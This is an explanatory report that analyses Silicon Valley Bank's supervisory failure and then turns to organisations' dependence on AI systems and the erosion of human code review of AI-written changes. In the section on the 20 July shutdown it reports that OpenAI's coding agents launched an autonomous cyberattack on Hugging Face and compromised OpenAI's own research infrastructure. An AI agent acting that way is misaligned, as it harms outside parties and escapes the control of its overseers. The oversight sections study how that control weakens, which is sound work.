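Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, about a quarter of all deposits. The bank ended the day with a negative cash balance of about $958 million, according to Hewlett (2023), who ran California's banking regulator. Customers had asked for another $100 billion by Friday morning, when the regulator closed the bank. The two days' requests totaled about 85 percent of its deposits. In 2008, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days.

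The bank had pledged little collateral at the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve lends to banks that need cash, and had not tried borrowing from it in 2022. Barr's team thought that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank, though it could have made the failure more orderly.

### What the supervisors were working on

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. But the Federal Reserve's published list of findings and their dates shows that few of them concerned the risk that brought the bank down.

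| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Technology, data and cybersecurity | 14 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 |
| Lending and credit losses | 3 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Trust services and outside suppliers | 2 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 |

The single finding on interest-rate risk was less than four months old when the bank failed. It required the bank to fix its model, not to reduce its exposure. Supervisors had issued 54 findings since 2019, and none led to an order for the bank to change its securities holdings, according to a speech covered in EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026).

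A count of findings is a crude measure. Supervisors may have been right about all 14 technology problems, and the three governance findings concerned weaknesses that made every other risk worse. Still, someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that supervision was strict.

### Four kinds of blind spot at one bank

Supervisors did not measure how fast depositors would leave. Many of the bank's customers had the same investors, who talked to one another and could advise dozens of companies to move their money on the same morning. The surveillance reports tracked outflows but did not cover the possibility of a sudden rush of withdrawals. The OIG found that supervisors, like the bank's managers, seemed to assume that loyalty would keep depositors at the bank.

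Other risks were *measured wrongly*. Examiners of regional banks commonly looked at core deposits as a share of assets. That ratio leaves out large time deposits and money placed by brokers, but it counts a start-up's $50 million current account as stable funding. On this measure, Silicon Valley Bank looked safer as it took in more uninsured money. The bank's own figures were also misleading after it changed the assumptions in its interest-rate model and its liquidity test.

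Supervisors never tested much of the bank's resilience. Under the transition rules, the Federal Reserve would not have stress-tested the bank until 2024. The supervisory team had proposed an in-depth review of interest-rate risk, but it dealt with governance and internal audit first and scheduled the review for May 2023, which turned out to be two months after the bank failed.

The most important failures were of the fourth kind, a risk *known and not acted on*. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but until November 2022 they raised them only as written advice or in conversation, neither of which obliged the bank to act. The surveillance staff did better. *Additional Topics*, the chapter on their work in the Federal Reserve's Barr review, concludes that they had "identified, analyzed, and escalated" rising rates, falling securities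 values and pressure on liquidity. But Barr's team could not establish how this work had influenced the supervision of the bank. The February briefing to the governors was for information and required no decision.

Supervisors knew the bank's exposure was growing, but not how close the bank was to failing, because that depended on how its depositors would behave. They also knew what share of its deposits was uninsured, which should have worried them most. Staff do not appear to have considered that share when they discussed the bank's new grades in January 2023, and they proposed leaving the liquidity grade at satisfactory.

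### Why they waited

The bank's two supervisory teams made opposite mistakes. The regional team saw that risk management was weak but gave the bank good ratings anyway, because it was profitable and the weakness had caused no losses. The large-bank team took weak risk management seriously but concentrated so much on committees, audit and procedures that it paid too little attention to the balance sheet. The team did not change its priorities after the June 2022 warning.

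Staffing was part of the problem. Between 2016 and 2022, the assets of the US banking sector grew by 37 percent, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent. The hours scheduled for supervising Silicon Valley Bank fell by more than 40 percent from 2017 to 2020.

Supervisors used a computer model to help decide how many hours to spend on each regional bank. Its recommendation for Silicon Valley Bank in 2019 was 4,870 hours, including 3,920 for credit and 50 for liquidity. One official told the Federal Reserve OIG that the model's designers had built it for banks with less than $10 billion in assets and checked it against the 2008 crisis. That history probably helps explain why so many of the hours were for credit. The San Francisco team spent more hours than the model recommended, but one interviewee still called the recommendations "a detrimental handcuff".

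But supervisors spent 24,719 hours on the bank in 2022, more than three times as many as in 2019, so a shortage of staff doesn't explain the delay that year. The Federal Reserve was still giving the bank low priority compared with other large banks. In September 2022, three months after the list of unrealised losses, a presentation to senior supervisors showed it in the lowest of the tiers used to allocate examination resources.

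The rules also changed abruptly at $100 billion in assets. Until the bank reached that size, the Federal Reserve supervised it much as it would a bank a fifth as large. It then faced tougher standards and a bigger team, although some requirements took years to come into force. Supervisors could see the bank approaching the threshold but did little to prepare, partly because leaders in Washington did not want them to apply large-bank standards early. The San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more people in March 2021, but the team and its risk specialists were not at full strength until August 2022. By then, the bank's assets had grown to $211 billion, from about $161 billion in June 2021.

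Finally, supervisors delayed acting while they gathered more evidence. In late 2021 the new team considered cutting the bank's ratings, but the old team had called the bank satisfactory only months before. Officials postponed the ratings by six months to let examiners build a stronger case. After downgrading the bank in August 2022, staff began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action that would have required the bank to fix its problems. They waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything to it, and several offices had to review each version. Almost seven months after the downgrade, the memorandum was still a draft, dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank failed.

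Examiners had reason to be cautious, since downgrading a sound bank can do it real harm and a bank is entitled to know the grounds. But such caution works poorly for interest-rate risk, because the most convincing evidence that a bank cannot cope with its losses arrives when depositors leave.

### The dispute over causes

Hardly anyone disputes this sequence of events. The argument is about why supervisors were so hesitant.

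Barr's review blamed the bank's managers first, then supervisors who underestimated the problems and were slow to insist that the bank fix them. In 2018 Congress relaxed the rules for mid-sized and large regional banks, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve, under the previous vice chair for supervision, Randal Quarles, rewrote its own requirements to match. The fourth of the review's *Key Takeaways*, the controversial one, is that these changes weakened the standards for Silicon Valley Bank and that a shift in policy over the same years made supervisors less assertive. Staff repeatedly told Barr's team that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no written policy required this. In 2021, for example, supervisors told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its technology problems, then dropped the matter because they thought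 policymakers would not pursue it.

The evidence that looser rules mattered is mixed. Barr's team calculated that under the earlier requirements, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17 percent short by February, so it would have had to act. Its regulatory capital would also have been $1.9 billion lower, because the old rules counted losses on available-for-sale securities. But the old rules also left out the held-to-maturity losses, which were eight times as large. The team conceded that the bank might have kept itself small enough to avoid the stricter requirements, and that higher standards might not have prevented the failure. The evidence is stronger that changes in supervision mattered, because raising the threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion delayed closer attention by at least three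 years.

Critics reply that supervisors did not use the powers they had. Testimony submitted to the House Oversight Committee in May 2023 argued that examiners' findings were not aimed at the financial risks that mattered, and that supervisors knew the bank was violating liquidity and risk-management standards but failed to enforce them. The liquidity shortfall of 2022 supports this, since Barr's own team called it a breach of regulation that should have led to an order for immediate action. Looser rules cannot explain that failure, because the regulation still applied to the bank.

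The OIG is harder to assign to either side. It lists the changes of 2018 and 2019 among the reasons supervision did not keep up with the bank's growth, along with too few examiners, too little experience of large banks and the pandemic pause. It also found that the Federal Reserve handled the bank's move to the large-bank programme badly, and that examiners should have looked much more closely at interest-rate risk.

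In June 2023, Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor who had voted for the 2019 changes, called for an independent review. After she became vice chair for supervision in 2025, the Federal Reserve hired the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences to conduct one. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that Barr's team had worked quickly and within a limited scope, and that the new review "is not about assigning blame".

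Starling's first report, published in September 2026, blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisors rather than deregulation or social media, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) pointed out that this report mainly assessed three earlier government reviews. A second report, published on 30 November, concluded that supervisors had known of major weaknesses months in advance and had been very active, but had not fixed the interest-rate problem. It also concluded that such difficulties keep recurring whichever officials or policies are in place (summarised in Chinese in CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源*, 2026). Starling plans two more reports, the last due in early 2027.

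Democratic senators doubt that the review is independent. In a letter published in February, they worried that it was meant to shift blame away from the deregulation Bowman had supported (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). In a second letter, released in June, they questioned Starling's apparent connections to Quarles (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

Starling's explanation and Barr's are closer than the politics suggests. An examiner who is afraid to act without overwhelming proof could be responding to a culture of risk aversion, to pressure from above, or to both. The two explanations would predict different things about supervision before 2018, and Starling has a point there, since Barr's team acknowledged that many of the problems resembled those found in earlier reviews of the Federal Reserve. But a long-standing habit of caution can get worse when leaders ask for more proof. As Barr's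 team admitted, one bank's failure can't show how much culture and pressure each contributed.

### What has changed since 2023

The Federal Reserve accepted all seven of the OIG's recommendations and promised to carry them out by the end of 2024. It agreed to use surveillance results when planning examinations, reconsider the model that allocated hours, and prepare earlier for banks about to cross the $100 billion threshold. These changes are sensible, and the first is meant to connect the people who saw the risk with the people who could act on it.

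Supervision changed direction under Bowman. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve published new operating principles directing examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. It also relaxed its rating rules for large banks. A holding company receives three ratings, for capital, liquidity and governance, and it can now count as well managed even if one of them is "Deficient-1", the second-worst grade. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had only one such rating, for governance, in August 2022. Under the old rule, it therefore lost its well-managed status and the freedom to make certain acquisitions. Bowman also planned to cut the supervision staff at the Federal Reserve's headquarters by about 30 percent by the end of 2026.

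Bowman has used the Starling findings to support these reforms. In October 2026 she said supervisors had known about the bank's main vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that she cited the review in testimony published on 30 November, when explaining how the Federal Reserve is restructuring supervision. Her opponents worry that examiners will become more timid. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership* describes a letter from senators about reports that she may have pressured examiners, or removed some of them, after bank executives complained.

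The new emphasis on financial risk would probably have helped in 2022, when the large-bank team focused on procedures while losses on the bonds grew more than tenfold. It would have helped less in 2019 and 2020. Interest rates were low then and the bank was profitable, so apart from the breached limits, an examiner's main reasons for concern were the bank's weak risk management and unusual depositors.

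## How organisations come to depend on AI and what happens when it is withdrawn

Examiners were lenient with Silicon Valley Bank partly because it was profitable. An organisation that uses AI can similarly look healthy because its output is rising, even as it loses the ability to work without the system. *Deployment dependence* is the extent to which an organisation can no longer do essential work in an acceptable time without a particular AI system or supplier. It grows as the organisation loses *fallback capacity*, which is the people, skills, tools and alternative suppliers that could take over if the system became unavailable.

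An organisation can use AI heavily but depend on it very little if it can easily get the work done another way. For example, a law firm might translate every letter with AI but be able to send the work to an agency the same afternoon. A hospital that uses AI only to schedule its operating theatres may depend on it a great deal if nobody there has drawn up the timetable by hand for three years.

### How dependence builds up

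Suppose an insurer's claims office receives 1,000 claims a day, and 50 people process 20 each. The insurer buys an AI system that reads each claim and drafts a decision for an employee to approve. Each employee can now process 40 claims a day, so the insurer stops replacing people who leave, until 25 remain.

At first those 25 could still process 20 claims each by hand. But they rarely do, and after a year or two they would manage perhaps 16. Then nobody updates the handbook for manual processing, and the specialist who used to answer difficult questions moves to another job because so few people ask. The insurer also rebuilds its other systems around the AI. Its payment software now accepts only the type of file that the AI produces, so anyone working by hand has to create that file too. By this point 20 people process 50 claims each with the AI, and could process about 8 each without it.

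| Stage | Staff | Claims per employee per day | Claims the office could process per day without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| AI drafts decisions and the insurer stops replacing leavers | 25 | 40 | 500 |
| Staff get out of practice | 25 | 40 | 400 |
| Manual procedures lapse and other systems come to need the AI | 20 | 50 | 160 |

Productivity has risen by 150 percent and fallback capacity has fallen by 84 percent. No step lowered productivity, and some steps raised it and reduced fallback capacity at the same time. When an employee leaves, the office divides the same 1,000 claims among fewer people, so productivity rises, but one fewer person could do the work by hand. The insurer's decisions were reasonable, because paying 25 people to sit idle in case the AI fails would be expensive and its competitors probably wouldn't do it.

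If the AI fails for half a day, the office falls about 420 claims behind. With overtime, it can process 1,100 claims a day once the system is back, so it catches up in a little over four days. If the AI is gone for 20 working days, the backlog reaches 16,800 claims and takes about eight months to clear. After a dozen half-day outages, an office could easily conclude that it copes well without AI, even though it has never been tested by a longer outage.

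If the organisation can switch to another supplier's AI in two days, the backlog is only 1,680 claims. Switching is probably the most realistic fallback for many organisations, since hiring and training 30 people takes months. But the second supplier has to be working, have room for new customers and be free of whatever fault stopped the first.

A single organisation has little control over those conditions, because they depend on what everyone else has chosen. A thousand insurers may each sensibly pick the best system on the market, and each may name the same competitor as its backup. The suppliers can also depend on one another. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use one of its data centres. SpaceX also makes Claude's rival Grok. A customer who keeps Grok as a backup for Claude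 may not know that both rely on the same company's data centres.

### Whether doctors lose skills

The third row of the table depends on the plausible assumption that people get worse at work they hand to AI, but the evidence for it is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified only one study with direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance declines after they have worked with AI.

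That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor inspects the bowel. The clinics used it on some days and not others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

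The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 procedures to 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

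But the clinics randomised which days used AI, not which doctors encountered it, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors were not necessarily busier, since they had stopped screening, but the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

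Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, fewer than they had found unaided a few months earlier. They may have lost a good deal of skill, with the AI making up for about half of the loss. It is equally possible that the patients had changed, which would lower detection with or without AI. The decline in unaided detection was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell by only 2.9 points, which could be chance. Clinics with the highest rates at the start dropped furthest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high figures tend to come down anyway.

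*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

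| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding ratio in Poland was 0.69. The Norwegian result is therefore hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but it is consistent with a smaller loss. The two teams also counted different growths, which limits the comparison. The result is weaker evidence about the newer doctors, because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase and all of them were still gaining experience.

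The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it, and some disliked its warning sound. Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so a loss of skill might fade once the AI is gone. Even then, doctors at a hospital that lost its AI overnight would be at their worst in the first few weeks.

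### Skills that people never acquire

People also need skills they have not yet learned. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant capable of writing the complete, correct code for both tasks. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

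The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. (Shen and Tamkin call this 17 percent, but it is closer to 15.) They also finished slightly sooner, although that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to review AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI did better because they learned from more of their own mistakes. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the group with AI.

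How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The four programmers who let it write all the code were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, those who delegated everything may have been less interested in Trio.

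The experiment cannot show that AI erodes skills people already have. It also lasted only about an hour and used a chat assistant that is now old and a library that no participant needed for their job. Shen and Tamkin did not test newer tools, which write and run code with less human involvement, but they expect these to impair learning more, which is plausible.

In their first trial run, 35 percent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers eventually moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. The participants were paid strangers with little reason to follow the rules, so they may have been able to work without AI and chosen not to. Even so, the tr
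ial runs show how an employer could overestimate how much its staff practise working unaided.

If AI is withdrawn, an organisation can fall back more easily on staff whose skills are rusty than on staff who never acquired them. An experienced programmer can probably get back into practice within weeks, while someone who never learned has to start from the beginning. As older staff retire, an organisation will have more people who never learned, and its output may not show the change. Direct comparisons of performance with and without AI can also mislead. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than on supervised exams without it, but cautions that the two also differed in format, timing and stakes, so AI may not explain the gap.

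### Dependence inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, released on 6 September 2026, describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with limited supervision. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the hours people worked.

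eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure, 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, measures running time, not output. Several agents often run at once, and an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds to the total. Losing the agents would therefore not necessarily slow research to a quarter of its pace. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours.

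OpenAI's figures on human help are less striking but probably better evidence of dependence. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments were not working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding its sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support and, as far as OpenAI knows, did not take them to another channel run by people. OpenAI also says that agents now resolve infrastructure problems that once required specialist support.

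This looks a lot like the claims office, where nobody asks the specialist any more. It is also a gain, since researchers get answers sooner and the specialists can do something more useful. OpenAI still has those specialists. The team that ended its sessions now spends the time improving its systems, and it could presumably restart the sessions next week. It is less clear whether the team could still handle the old volume of questions after two or three years, especially if research had sped up in the meantime.

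### The shutdown of 20 July

OpenAI has also described withdrawing part of its own infrastructure. During the summer, its agents had launched an autonomous cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are isolated software environments where a model can, for example, write and run programs without affecting anything else. OpenAI later restored the service with much tighter restrictions.

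OpenAI used much less computing power for reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, while teams rebuilt their workflows to suit the new rules. Part of the drop was deliberate, because OpenAI paused this training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Until 6 August, most of the computing power for experiments with Astra, its newest class of model, went to testing safety and security improvements.

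On 7 August, OpenAI imposed a second restriction, limiting Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence suggested that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that the other models had already been using nearly three times as much computing power as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

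So researchers adapted within days, which is good evidence of resilience but weaker evidence that they could do without Astra. OpenAI's figures measure only how busy its chips were, and the chips could have been about as busy even if the substitute experiments were less valuable than the ones they replaced.

When OpenAI restricted one class of model in August, researchers could use others. But in July it had shut down a service that many kinds of training shared, and computing use dropped until teams had adapted to the restored version. An organisation that has three AI models but runs them all through one piece of software may have much less fallback capacity than it thinks.

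Neither event shows how OpenAI's researchers would manage without their coding agents. OpenAI does not report that the researchers lost access to the agents, and if they kept it, the agents may have helped with the rebuilding. Finding out would require a withdrawal drill, in which an organisation deliberately switches off an AI system.

### What could take an AI system away

An organisation can lose an AI system through an outage, a flaw that many users share, a security shutdown, a legal or commercial withdrawal, or the failure of the supplier. The cause affects how long the system is unavailable and which fallbacks still work.

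Outages are common and usually short. On 25 November 2026, some ChatGPT users had problems for 4 hours and 24 minutes (IsAIDownNow, *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026*, 2026). Two days earlier, errors affected Anthropic's large and small Claude models together for 1 hour and 18 minutes (IsAIDownNow, *Claude problems on 23 November 2026*, 2026). A customer using one Claude model as a backup for another would have gained little.

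ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble on the morning of 3 September, which Walker (2026) called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool for about 34 minutes, and a second spell of errors followed. Xinhua also reported that some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, and that Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, which it had fixed by 9:16 a.m. Pacific time.

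SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents a data centre from SpaceX, so the same fault may have brought down both Grok and Claude, but nobody has confirmed this. OpenAI's routing error sounds like a separate problem. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers identified no common cause, so the outages may have overlapped by coincidence or because of a dependency that outsiders cannot see. Customers who rely on one of these services as the backup for another would need to know which it was.

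None of these outages is known to have caused a large failure at an organisation that relied on the AI, but they were too short to reveal much. Even in the longest one, the invented claims office would have lost about half a working day.

A shared flaw is different because the system keeps answering. For several weeks in August and September 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic later reported that the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to one model in the worst hour. Customers received no error message to prompt a switch to a fallback. A more serious flaw could force thousands of organisations to stop using a model and look for a replacement on the same day.

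Security shutdowns can last longer than outages, because the owner has to find out what went wrong before it can safely restart the system. OpenAI's pause in training its latest models lasted two weeks. The pause delayed OpenAI's research, but customers could still use ChatGPT, so we can learn little from it about the effects of shutting down a widely used model.

A supplier can also decide to stop serving a customer, or a court or regulator can make it stop. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Windsurf, which makes coding software, was reportedly about to be bought by OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor. It kept operating by using other models and buying access to Claude through other companies, but it warned its users of shortages. Alternatives are easier to find in this kind of withdrawal than in a general outage, because the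 technology still works for everyone else. But waiting will not restore access, and the customer may have only days to find a replacement.

If an AI supplier fails, its customers could lose the service permanently. Builder.ai, a London company that used AI to build apps for businesses and had once been worth more than $1 billion, became insolvent in May 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash. Its customers had to look for other suppliers, but it was a small part of the market. None of the largest AI suppliers has failed. If one did, its models might well keep running under a new owner, since they would be among its most valuable assets. The danger would be greatest if the computers running the models stopped before anyone had agreed to pay for them, which is one argument for special rules for critical suppliers.

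## How human oversight of AI weakens while it still appears to work

An organisation that keeps its AI systems can still be harmed if the people who should catch the systems' mistakes stop catching them. In software, the main safeguard is code review, in which a colleague reads a programmer's proposed change before it joins the shared code. When AI has written the change, the review may be the first time anyone looks at it closely. A company can go on requiring and recording reviews while its reviewers read less and less of what they approve.

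### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, such as by checking AI-written code for errors. The paper covers research at AI companies, but its terms also apply to other work. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the work needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight needed and what people achieve.

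A company's achieved oversight can fall far short of its capacity, even if it employs excellent reviewers, because careful review costs money and slows everyone down. Counting approvals does not measure achieved oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

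Automation can narrow the gap. If AI does the routine coding, researchers have more time for checking. AI agents also leave detailed logs, and other AI systems can monitor them continuously, which few human programmers would accept. The agents might also make fewer mistakes than people, which would reduce the need for oversight.

Researchers may spend the time that AI saves them on more research rather than on oversight, or the company may decide that it needs fewer researchers. Those who remain write less code themselves, so they can lose the detailed knowledge that helps them spot errors. AI may make more mistakes than people, or mistakes that are harder to notice, and it produces more work per hour that needs checking. Chan and colleagues also point out that if AI speeds up research, each decision matters more, because the next model could be a bigger improvement over the last.

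They don't estimate which effects will win. The effect of volume is the easiest to work out, because it needs only some arithmetic.

### A reviewer with too much to read

Suppose a reviewer has 160 working hours a month, and each change takes about an hour to check properly. At first there are 112 changes a month, so the reviewer's *utilisation*, the share of working hours spent checking, is 70 percent. The number of changes then grows by 8 percent a month.

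In the simplest model of a queue, where work arrives at random and some reviews take longer than others, the average time between submission and approval is

time to approval = time per review ÷ (1 − utilisation)

| Month | Changes submitted | Utilisation | Average time to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | 70% | 3.3 working hours |
| 1 | 121 | 76% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 131 | 82% | 5.4 |
| 3 | 141 | 88% | 8.5 |
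| 4 | 152 | 95% | 21 |
| 5 | 165 | 103% | Grows without limit |

The workload rises by the same percentage each month, but the delay grows slowly at first and then very fast. The reviewer has 48 spare hours a month to catch up after busy days at 70 percent utilisation, but fewer than eight at 95 percent. The formula gives the delay that a steady workload would eventually produce, so real delays in a queue growing this quickly would lag behind those in the table. From the fifth month the reviewer cannot keep up at all, and by the end of the twelfth about 470 changes are waiting, which is nearly three months' work.

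A backlog of that size would be a good warning, but it will probably never appear. Programmers start complaining when approval takes a day instead of an afternoon, and the reviewer can easily satisfy them by spending less time on each change. If the reviewer speeds up just enough to stay at 70 percent utilisation, after a year each review takes 24 minutes.

Suppose that one change in 20 contains a serious flaw and that an hour's review catches 80 percent of these flaws. If each minute of review catches the same share of the remaining flaws, a 24-minute review catches about 47 percent.

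| | At the start | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted per month | 112 | 282 |
| Share of changes reviewed | 100% | 100% |
| Reviewer's utilisation | 70% | 70% |
| Average time to approval | 3.3 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Time spent on each change | 60 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Serious flaws that get through per month | About 1 | About 7 |

The work now needs 282 hours of review a month and gets 112, so the oversight gap is 170 hours. A manager who saw only the first four rows would think the process had improved, because the team gets two and a half times as much done, someone still reviews every change, and approvals come faster. Over the year about 46 flaws have entered the code, twice as many as if every change had received its full hour of review. These flaws are the accumulating exposure, and most may have no visible effect for a long time.

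Even a diligent and sensible reviewer may come to rely on a quick look, because 95 percent of the changes contain no serious flaw and a quick look nearly always turns out to have been enough.

### Code review in public AI projects

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for signs of declining attention in public code. They studied 2,135 GitHub repositories (collections of code) belonging to 224 organisations, of which 179 were AI developers and the rest were larger organisations with notable AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter's data included between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes.

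Coding agents often leave traces, such as a note crediting Claude as co-author or an agent's account name. Bodkin and colleagues found such traces in 17 percent of proposed changes by the second quarter of 2026. The true share must be higher, since some tools leave no traces. The researchers separately analysed 42 "fleet" accounts, each with at least 300 changes accepted in one quarter.

The researchers counted a change as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. Among changes without detected AI use, the share reviewed stayed close to 80 percent throughout. AI-assisted changes were reviewed somewhat less often overall, but that difference disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more regular contributors.

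The study also counted the comments reviewers attached to particular lines of code, as a rough measure of attention. Earlier research had linked participation in reviews to fewer defects after release, so this count is probably somewhat informative. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the study's totals.

| | Early 2024, no detected AI use | June 2026, no detected AI use | June 2026, AI-assisted |
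|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Compared with early 2024 | 100% | 46% | 36% |
| Lines per reviewed change | About 370 | About 600 | About 770 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, but much of that drop occurred because changes became longer. Comments per change fell by only about a quarter. In June 2026, AI-assisted changes received as many comments as other changes, so their lower rate per line is due entirely to their length.

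Longer code changes may not need proportionately more review. AI can be wordy, and a change may now include more tests and explanatory notes that are quick to read. Bodkin and colleagues also counted automatically generated files, which reviewers can reasonably skip. Wordiness could therefore explain most of the fall in comments per line, but not the fall in comments per change. Automated pre-checks might explain the latter, because fixing simple bugs before a person sees the code leaves less to comment on. Some discussion may also have moved elsewhere, and the study excluded comments in the overall summary of a review.

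A change in the mix of projects is a less likely explanation. The number of active repositories in the study more than doubled, but the decline was similar among the 332 that were active in every quarter.

The remaining explanations are hard to separate because the study measured comments rather than mistakes. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who scrolls to the bottom and clicks "approve". Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention", which seems about right. The steady review rate is not evidence against reduced attention, since the invented reviewer also had a perfect review rate.

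The rate is also steady partly because it leaves out the fleet accounts. People reviewed about half of those accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20 percent in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all accepted changes tripled to 15 percent. With every group included, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 76 to 68 percent. This fall may be less alarming than it sounds, because it was smaller in repositories that were active throughout. Many bulk changes could also be routine updates that need little attention, but the researchers did not examine what the changes contained.

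### Automation inside AI companies

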